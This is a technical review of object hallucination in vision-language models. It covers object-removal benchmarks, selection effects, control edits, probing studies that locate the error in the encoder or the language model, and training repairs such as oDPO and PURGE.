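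A correct "yes" before the edit is weak evidence that a model saw the object, since Lan and colleagues found that POPE scores barely fell when most of the image was missing. In BEAF, LLaVA-1.5 13B changed its answer from "yes" to "no" for 24.3% of the removed objects, so something in the erased area must have affected those answers. For the 72.0% where it said "yes" both times, the answers don't show whether it saw the object before the edit.

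Removing an object can show that the scene is enough to produce a "yes", whether or not the model saw the object beforehand. But whether the model saw it matters a great deal for the claim that the model overrode clear evidence of absence. A model that can't make out a fork on a crowded table can't tell that the fork has been removed either, so guessing from the table is reasonable.

Showing the model a close-up would help to separate these cases. *DO-Bench* does this, and LLaVA-1.5 7B still missed 32% of the objects in the close-ups. But the close-ups show only out-of-place objects that are present, not typical objects before their removal, so they can't show whether a model would have recognized the object it later wrongly reported as present.

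*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* needs photographs in which the model located an object by sight, and uses removal to exclude doubtful cases. It erases the object from each photograph and drops the photograph if the model still detects the object from context alone. This is cautious, because the model may have seen the object in some of the dropped photographs too.

### How often the model says "yes" anyway

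The estimates that LLaVA-1.5 13B said "yes" to about 30% of the absent objects that nobody had removed, and Shikra to about 10%, rest on BEAF's published totals. The dataset has 8,293 questions about present objects and 17,825 about absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 13B had a recall of 93.4% and a precision of 56.3%, and Shikra had 76.9% and 74.9%. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Shikra |
|---|---|---|
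| Correct "yes" answers: recall × 8,293 | 7,746 | 6,377 |
| All "yes" answers: the line above ÷ precision | 13,758 | 8,514 |
| False yeses: the difference | 6,012 | 2,137 |
| False yeses about removed objects: 72.2% or 31.6% of 1,727 | 1,247 | 546 |
| False yeses about other absent objects | 4,765 | 1,591 |
| As a share of the other 16,098 questions | 29.6% | 9.9% |

This assumes that each edited image has exactly one question about the removed object, which would make 1,727 such questions in all. The published counts fit this assumption, because excluding those questions leaves 12,471 about absent objects in the edited images, or 7.2 per image, compared with 3,627 in the original photographs, or 7.3 per image.

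A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain the gap between removed and other absent objects, which is 43 percentage points for LLaVA and 22 for Shikra. The comparison is also demanding, because BEAF took its other absent objects from POPE, which by design includes objects that are common or usually accompany those in the picture.

But two explanations fit the gap equally well. The removed object was originally in the scene, so the surroundings suggest it more strongly than they do most absent objects. It is also the only object in the comparison that could have left traces in the image.

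PURGE includes unedited photographs in which an object is absent but something that usually accompanies it is present, such as water without a boat. The original model wrongly output "yes" for 56% of these, compared with 65% of the inpainted images, so false reports are common even in images that cannot contain traces of editing.

However, another of PURGE's results shows that the companion object is responsible for only a small part of such errors. Its developers sorted unedited photographs by whether the object and its companion were there:

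| Model | False yes, companion present (%) | False yes, companion absent (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 68 | 55 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 | 42 | 11 |

Most of the false reports would apparently have occurred without the companion. Even the differences may be inflated, because the method chooses the companion with the strongest apparent effect. The models also performed surprisingly badly. LLaVA answered "yes" for 68% of absent objects when the companion was present, but for only 60% of objects that were present with their companions. This suggests unusually hard images or a problem in the test, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

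A model may also report a removed object because it remembers the original photograph, having learned that this particular kitchen has a sink rather than that kitchens usually do. Li and colleagues argue from their POPEv2 results that models hallucinate more on images they saw in training. Memory is a less likely explanation for results on BEAF, which uses photographs from a validation set, though many training sets include MSCOCO images. Testing on new photographs would rule memory out.

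### Benchmarks built from failures

Suppose researchers edit 10,000 images and a model fails on 500 of them. If they publish only those 500 as a benchmark, the model will fail on all or nearly all of them. If it had failed on 5,000 and they had published those, its score would be just as bad, so the benchmark can't show whether the model failed on 5% or 50% of the edited images.

This applies to the description rates in the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark, which includes only images that produced errors, and to the benchmark that *AutoHallusion* built from successful "attacks", its term for edits and questions designed to make a model fail. Both benchmarks are good evidence that such errors happen and can be useful for studying them, but neither can be used to estimate how common the errors are.

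Selection also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of images, independently of each other. On a benchmark made from the first model's failures, the first will fail on every image and the second on 20%. The second model appears to fail one-fifth as often, although the two are equally good. A newer model can therefore appear to be an improvement even if it is no better.

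Keeping only the images on which a model fails raises the share of bad edits. Suppose 5% of edits leave obvious traces that always lead to a "yes", and the model fails on 5% of the clean edits. Out of 1,000 images, 50 failures come from traces and about 48 from clean edits, so bad edits make up about half of the resulting benchmark. A benchmark built from failures therefore needs much stricter checks than one that keeps every image.

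BEAF selected images without regard to the models' answers, but it discarded those that were hard to edit, such as one in which a dog still seemed to be lying on an erased sofa. Its rates therefore apply to objects that are easy to remove cleanly, which are rarely the largest in the picture.

### Control edits

When a test erases an object and then asks about that same object, there is always some doubt about whether traces of it remain in the image. Another design asks about an object that was never in the photograph, and so can't have left traces, and instead erases an object that usually appears with it.

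In an invented example, 200 photographs each show a desk with a monitor and a potted plant but no keyboard. Asked whether there is a keyboard, a model answers "yes" for 60 of them, or 30%. After someone erases the monitor, it answers "yes" for 24, or 12%. The 18-point drop could overstate the monitor's influence, because any edit might make the model less likely to answer "yes".

The control edit is to erase the plant from a second copy of each photograph. If the model then reports a keyboard in 54 of the copies, or 27%, editing alone accounts for about 3 points, which leaves

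(30 − 12) − (30 − 27) = 15 points

for the monitor. The original rate cancels out, so the estimate is simply the difference between the two edited versions, 27 − 12.

With 200 photographs, this estimate is still rough. Suppose that in 40 photographs the model outputs "yes" only when the plant is erased, and in 10 only when the monitor is erased. The standard error is √(50 − 30²/200)/200, or about 3.4 points, and doubling it gives a margin of about 7 points either way.

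The plant also has to be a fair control. It should be about as large as the monitor and as easy to erase, or the two edits will damage the image by different amounts. It should also be unrelated to keyboards. If plants are common in offices, erasing one makes the scene look slightly less like an office, and the estimate of the monitor's effect will be too low.

Even a fairly measured drop of 15 points would not prove that the model had learned which objects go together. It might have mistaken part of the monitor for a keyboard. Replacing the monitor with something that looks similar but has no connection with keyboards, such as a framed picture, would help to test this. Asking about an unrelated absent object, such as a kettle, would also help. If false reports of kettles fell by 15 points too, removing the monitor had made the model more cautious in general.

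The figure also doesn't measure everything the desk contributes. Erasing the monitor leaves the mouse and the office chair in the image, and they may account for much of the remaining 12%. If any one of several objects is enough to suggest a keyboard, erasing just one will have little effect, however strongly the model relies on them together.

BEAF contains the images for such a test. Its questions about other objects stay the same for every edited copy, so models answer questions about a keyboard after a monitor, a mouse or a chair has been removed. Moon and colleagues display some of these answers as grids, with a row for each removed object and a column for each question. However, their Indecision score combines all the changed answers, whether or not the removed object is related to the one in the question.

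That score does limit how large the average effect could be. LLaVA-1.5 13B changed about 1,200 of its answers about other objects, or 6.4%. Even if every one of these had changed from a false yes to a correct no, the false yes rate for other absent objects would have fallen by less than 10 percentage points. Most of the object pairs are probably unrelated, so the effect could be much larger for a related pair, such as a monitor and a keyboard.

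### Errors and the strength of co-occurrence

If co-occurrence causes these errors, they should be more common for objects that go together more often. Zhou and colleagues, in their overview of earlier benchmarks, credit BEAF and ROHE with testing co-occurrence because both remove objects. But removing an object doesn't vary how strongly the rest of the scene suggests it. A test of the fifth premise would have to compare strong and weak associations, and few benchmarks do so:

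| Benchmark | Control edit to an unrelated object | Co-occurrence strength |
|---|---|---|
| BEAF | In the data, but not analyzed separately | Not measured |
| MERLIM | None | Not measured |
| ROHE | None | Not measured; results by type of object |
| Masked-Object-Hallucination | None | Not measured; results by type of scene |
| ReactBench | None | Used to choose the pairs |
| Causal-HalBench | None | Used to choose the objects |
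| DO-Bench | None | Not measured; varies the wording of the question |
| AutoHallusion | Random insertions, in one test of GPT-4V | Three levels, in the same test |
| VisualFLIP | Yes | Not measured |
| PURGE | None | Companion present or absent, in unedited photographs |

ReactBench comes close to isolating the effect of co-occurrence, since Zhou and colleagues calculated the conditional probability of every pair of objects before choosing which to use. But their main results give only one accuracy per model for the whole erasure task. Grouping the pairs by the probability of the erased object given the one that remains, for example 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and above 0.6, would show whether models fail more often on the strongest associations.

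*DO-Bench* increases what it calls the contextual prior step by step, but only by making the user's false statement more confident. The photograph and all its contextual cues stay the same.

A rising error rate would still need careful interpretation. Objects that nearly always accompany another tend to be attached to it or close beside it, like the wheels of a skateboard, which makes them harder to erase cleanly. The inpainting program may also be more likely to paint them back in. The comparison would need to use objects of similar size, and people who don't know what was erased would have to confirm that it was gone.

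Editing a test image also cannot show that co-occurrence in the training data caused an error, because it changes only the model's input. Showing this would require training models on data in which the objects appear together more or less often, then testing them on the same edited photographs. PURGE's developers acknowledge this limit and don't take their results as proof of a single cause for the associations their models had learned.

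## Where the false report arises in the model

When a model reports a sink that someone has erased, the answer doesn't reveal which part of the model went wrong. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- The vision encoder's features show that the sink is gone, but the language model expects a sink in a kitchen, and that expectation outweighs the features.
- The vision encoder itself produces features that indicate a sink, because the rest of the kitchen looks like a place with one. The language model then reports what it receives.
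- Training included many answers about what is in an image and few about what is missing, so the model never learned when to say "no".

They make different predictions about an edited pair and about two related tests:

| Explanation | Features of the edited image | Scene given as an accurate text description | Absent objects that don't suit the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model outweighs the image | Show that the sink is gone | Still reports a sink | Few false reports |
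| Vision encoder signals a sink | Still indicate a sink | Doesn't report a sink | Few false reports |
| Training rarely covered absence | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Many false reports |

### The language model without an image

The simplest way to study the language model's contribution is to remove the image. Villa and colleagues gave MERLIM's questions about relations, such as whether a water bottle has a sticker, to language models alone and let them answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". They conclude that the language model provides a strong prior for such questions.

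However, a language model that usually says "no" will do well if "no" is usually right. MERLIM's negative versions of the questions help to correct for this. If a model says "no" equally often to both versions, regardless of the objects, its two accuracies add up to 100%. A higher total is a sign that it knows something about the answers. These are the results for the more plausible of MERLIM's two question sets, on the original images:

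| Model | Image | Positive questions (%) | Negative questions (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | No | 55.8 | 47.8 | 103.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | No | 43.1 | 55.5 | 98.6 |
| Vicuna-13B | No | 55.6 | 47.8 | 103.4 |
| FlanT5-XL | No | 54.7 | 65.8 | 120.5 |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL | Yes | 67.8 | 49.8 | 117.6 |
| InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XL | Yes | 70.2 | 63.9 | 134.1 |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B | Yes | 76.8 | 45.3 | 122.1 |

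Three of the four language models did little better than a fixed preference for "yes" or "no" would. The fourth, FlanT5-XL, did about as well without an image as BLIP-2, which adds a vision encoder to it. That comparison overstates how well FlanT5-XL did, because the figures without an image leave out questions a model declined to answer, and FlanT5-XL declined about a third of the positive ones.

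Like blind answering in early VQA, these questions measure only the language prior, because they provide no information about the rest of the picture.

Villa and colleagues also measured how sensitive the models' answers were to each part of the input. For every token a model wrote, they calculated the gradient of its score, which is how much the score would change if the input changed slightly. They then divided the total among the image, the question and the words already written:

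| Model | Image (%) | Question (%) | Earlier words of the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7 | 44.8 | 28.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 24.9 | 47.5 | 29.0 |

Villa and colleagues take this as evidence that the first words of an answer largely determine which objects a model hallucinates later. But for LLaVA-1.5, the share for earlier words is only one point higher than the share for the image. The averages also include words such as "the" and "and", which depend mainly on grammar. Comparing the shares for real and hallucinated objects would be more informative. Earlier words also can't explain a false "yes" to a polling probe, since "yes" is usually the first word of the answer.

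### Objects deleted from a text description

A text description that leaves out one object tests the language model better, because no vision encoder is involved. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that plan tasks for a household robot. Each model received a task and a list of the objects in the scene, and had to write goals, such as which object should end up inside another. The researchers deleted a required object from the list and counted how often the goals still included it.

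In the simulated homes of VirtualHome, this happened for between 8% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Mistral Large) of the deleted objects, with GPT-4o at 31%. In BEHAVIOR, a second simulator with simpler tasks, the rates were between 3% and 29%. A language model can therefore report an object that isn't there even when its information about the scene is accurate.

The task had named or implied the absent object. In one case, the task was to put the books into a carton, and the model's goals put two books there even though the list contained none. The instruction is enough to explain this error. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect co-occurrence because models tended to include a deleted washing machine but not deleted soap.

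Another test suggests that the instruction mattered more than the scene. The researchers replaced all the objects on the list with objects from an unrelated scene. If the surrounding objects had caused the errors, this should have reduced them. But the error rate in VirtualHome rose in 12 of 13 model settings, reaching 61% for GPT-4o. In BEHAVIOR it changed by less than seven points in either direction. The comparison isn't exact, because this test removed every object the task needed instead of just one.

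In a smaller test, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three vision-language models a task that mentioned an object missing from the scene, and presented the scene as either an image or text. The rate of false reports was only 2 to 5 points lower with text, at 30% to 41%, so most of these errors evidently didn't need a vision encoder. A polling probe also names the object, so its wording may contribute to false "yes" answers, though a question, unlike an instruction, doesn't presuppose that the object is there.

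### Whether the features show that the object is gone

If the language model is at fault, the features it receives should show that the object is missing. To check this, Li and colleagues, who made POPEv2, trained linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features, on the outputs of a model's vision encoder, its connector and every layer of its language model. The classifiers learned from ordinary images to tell whether a certain kind of object was there. Li and colleagues then applied them to images in which a black patch covered the object.

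The classifiers were right about 95% to 100% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the fault is mainly in the language modeling head, the last step, which turns a hidden state (the model's internal values for a token) into probabilities for the next token. They also found that the head tended to give absent objects higher scores when those objects often occur with the ones in the image. In a photograph with a person, a bed and a remote, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than some other absent objects.

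This is the best evidence that the information reaches the language model, because the rest of the scene still suited the covered object, whereas *NoLan* tested an encoder only with random absent objects. However, a black patch is easier to notice than bare countertop, so the encoder may do worse after inpainting.

The results also don't establish that the false report arises in the head. The head receives only the hidden state of the final token, while each classifier used an average over many tokens. The 95% figure that Li and colleagues compare with the model's answers comes from the image tokens in the last layer, which the head never receives. The earlier layers may not have passed the information to the final token. Training a classifier on that token alone would help determine whether they did.

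Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that language priors suppress visual information without erasing it. They tracked how highly each layer ranked correct and invented words. The ranks were steady when the image was a solid color and fluctuated when it was a normal photograph. This shows that the image affects the middle layers, but it doesn't show that those layers contain the right answer about a particular object.

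### Whether the encoder signals the missing object

Some researchers look for the source of the error in the image features instead. Che, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, focus on specific image tokens. Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, developed a method called CIPHER for what they call vision-induced hallucinations. It works as follows:

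1. Take 5,000 MSCOCO photographs with captions, and have GPT-3.5 add plausible but absent objects to each caption.
2. Partly turn each photograph into noise, then have Stable Diffusion remove the noise, guided by the altered caption. The result keeps the original layout but may now include, for example, a bunch of grapes. Make five versions of each photograph.
3. Give the vision-language model the original photograph with its original caption, then each edited version with that same caption. In each layer, average the hidden states over the words of the caption, and average the results for the five edited versions.
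4. Subtract the original average from the edited one: δ = h_edited − h_original.
5. Stack the 5,000 differences and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions, v₁ to v_r, that best account for them. For LLaVA-1.5, r is 8.
6. While the model writes a new answer, remove the part of its hidden state that lies along these directions:

h_clean = h − Σⱼ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩vⱼ.

For example, if the hidden state were (3, 2) and the only direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 2). Dastmalchi and colleagues apply this in layers 16 to 32 of the language model. The table gives the share of captions that mention an absent object. Nullu is an earlier method that finds its directions by altering text instead of images.

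| Model | Unmodified, beam search (%) | Nullu (%) | CIPHER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.1 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 13.6 |

The reduction is substantial, and the captions stayed about as similar to human-written ones as before. But CIPHER provides little evidence that the encoder signals objects that aren't there. Its edited images are meant to contain the added grapes, so an encoder that indicates grapes is working correctly. Stable Diffusion also redraws the whole picture, so the differences include any other changes this causes. Repainting the photographs with their original captions would have been a control. The correction also takes place inside the language model, and altering text achieved roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the reduction.

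To exclude answers that came from context, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* used LaMa to erase each of 6,403 labeled objects in MSCOCO photographs. It kept an object only if LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL3.5-8B all identified it in the original and none reported it in the edited copy. Only 2,248 objects (35%) met both conditions.

The other 4,155 include both objects that at least one model reported after the removal and objects that at least one model missed in the original. The study combines the two groups, so 4,155 is an upper limit on how many objects any of the models reported from context. Leftover traces of the objects could also explain some of the reports made after the removal.

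The same study then replaced the features of the object's patches with an average feature just before the image features entered the language model. The models still listed the object in 19% to 33% of cases, compared with 58% to 83% when the features were intact. Also replacing two rings of patches around the object lowered the range to 11% to 21%.

Context alone is unlikely to explain all of these answers, because the models hadn't reported the same objects after LaMa erased them. The encoder probably spread information about the objects to patches elsewhere in the image. This inference is tentative because the filter required the models to identify every object, yet they listed only 58% to 83% of them even with intact features. The filter may have used a different question.

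An encoder that spreads information this way could also use the rest of the kitchen to add signs of a sink to the features of bare countertop. The study can't show whether this happens because it discarded the photographs in which models reported the erased object.

### Too little training on absence

He and colleagues, who blame a lack of training on absence, don't count how often the training data mention it.

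The explanation is too broad in its simplest form. In Jayakumar and Thilak's tests, LLaVA-1.5 rarely said "yes" to absent objects that POPE picked at random, so it can say "no" when an object doesn't suit the scene. A narrower version, that the model has had too little practice with kitchens that lack a sink, fits better.

To address the problem, He and colleagues developed oDPO, a form of direct preference optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another. oDPO keeps the answer the same and compares two images, one of which has had an object erased. For instance, "The color of the cat in the image is gray" should be more probable with the cat than without it. Let

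g(v) = log[π(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x, v)],

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. g(v) measures how much training has raised the log-probability of answer y to question x about image v. For an original v and its edited copy v′, oDPO minimizes

−log σ(β(g(v) − g(v′))),

where β sets the strength of the preference, plus a term that keeps the answer probable for the original image.

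After training on 19,000 examples, LLaVA-1.5 7B was right about both images in 61.7% of ROHE's pairs, up from 39.2%. The 13B version improved from 27.5% to 44.7%. Both still recognized more than 98% of the objects in the original images, so they had not simply become more likely to answer "no". Ordinary DPO on the same examples changed both scores by less than a point, so the improvement came from the edited images.

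This supports the idea that the models had lacked a certain kind of training. But oDPO makes answers about the cat less probable when the cat is gone, rather than teaching the models to say that an object is absent, so it would also help a model whose language prior was too strong. The models may also have learned to recognize traces of inpainting. That can't be the whole explanation, because on another benchmark, Object HalBench, the share of the 7B model's descriptions that mentioned an absent object also fell, from 53% to 34%.

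The 7B model's score rose from 12.5% to 38.6% for appliances and from 74.6% to 86.8% for animals. The gap between the two categories remained large, and a general lack of training on absent objects doesn't explain it.

### What a successful repair can show

Two other methods train models specifically against errors that come from context. HII-DPO, from Yang and colleagues, covers an object in an image, has the model write alternative sentences about it, and trains the model to prefer a sentence without invented objects. PURGE, from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, uses unlearning, which lowers the probability of chosen answers, to weaken "yes" answers that depend on the background. The PURGE figures here are for PURGE-D, the variant with the lowest error rates on these tests:

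| Training | Error | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HII-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 7B | "Yes" about a covered object | 52.2 | 28.1 |
| HII-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Covered object in description | 68.6 | 18.8 |
| HII-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 13B | "Yes" about a covered object | 69.5 | 43.8 |
| HII-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 13B | Covered object in description | 67.9 | 17.5 |
| PURGE | False yes, inpainted images | 64.8 | 15.8 |
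| PURGE | False yes, unedited images with a companion object | 56.0 | 14.9 |

The errors became much less common, but this doesn't prove that the training changed the part of the model that caused them. Suppose, as in Yang and colleagues' account, that a model adds the evidence from the image to a prior and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. When the sink has been edited out of a kitchen, a good encoder would contribute −3, but a faulty one contributes only −1. The language model's prior adds 2, so the total is 1 and the model wrongly answers "yes". Training that lowers the prior to 0 brings the total to −1, and the model correctly answers "no" even though the encoder is still faulty. With a real sink, the image might contribute 3, so the answer remains "yes".

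The PURGE repair left the vision encoder frozen. If the encoder's features had been the same with and without the object, no change to the later parts could have taught the model to tell the two cases apart. The features must therefore have contained some useful information, unless the model just started saying "no" more often. But after PURGE training, LLaVA-1.6 recognized more of the objects that were present on POPE's random questions.

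But the original LLaVA-1.6 was only 67% accurate on those questions, while Xiao and colleagues measured 90% for a model of the same generation. The PURGE tests apparently put the untrained model at a disadvantage, so the gains may be exaggerated.

PURGE's developers also compared training different parts of LLaVA-1.6. Training only the language model, with their PURGE-M variant, lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 41% to 29%. Training the connector as well lowered it to 11%. They infer that the connector is important, but they didn't train it alone, and training both also adjusted more parameters.

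HII-DPO's results have a different weakness. The benchmark asks only about covered objects, so a model would score better by saying "no" to everything. When Yang and colleagues combined covered and original images in training, false yeses fell to 13.5%, but as a side effect the model became more reluctant to give details and did slightly worse on general questions.

### Separating the explanations

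The three explanations are mostly compatible. A lack of training on absence would explain how an error came about, and the other two concern where it arises. Poor training could leave the language model with too strong a prior, and the encoder with features that represent whole scenes better than single objects. Weak features and a strong prior can also combine to produce an error that neither would cause alone. The explanations do conflict over whether the encoder's features are enough to show that the object is gone, and the answer may differ for a large sofa and a small fork.

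An experiment on edited kitchen images that people have checked could separate the encoder's contribution from the language model's. Researchers would encode the filled-in stretch of countertop twice, once as part of the kitchen and once on a plain gray background. They would then give the language model each set of features for that area, with average features everywhere else, and ask whether there is a sink. The pixels in that area are identical, so if only the features from the kitchen led to a "yes", the encoder must have added signs of a sink from the surroundings.

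For the same kitchens, the researchers would also give the language model an accurate list of the remaining objects and ask whether there is a sink. If the model answered "yes" to the list but "no" to both sets of countertop features, its learned association between kitchens and sinks would be the more likely cause. The object-localization study replaced image features, and HEAL used lists of objects, but neither did both for the same scenes.

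Testing the training explanation would require several copies of one model with the same encoder. Some would train on questions about absent objects that suit the scene, such as a sink missing from a kitchen, some on questions about absent objects that don't, such as a surfboard in a kitchen, and some on neither. If the surfboard questions reduced the errors as much as the sink questions did, the original model's errors would be due to too few training questions with the answer "no".
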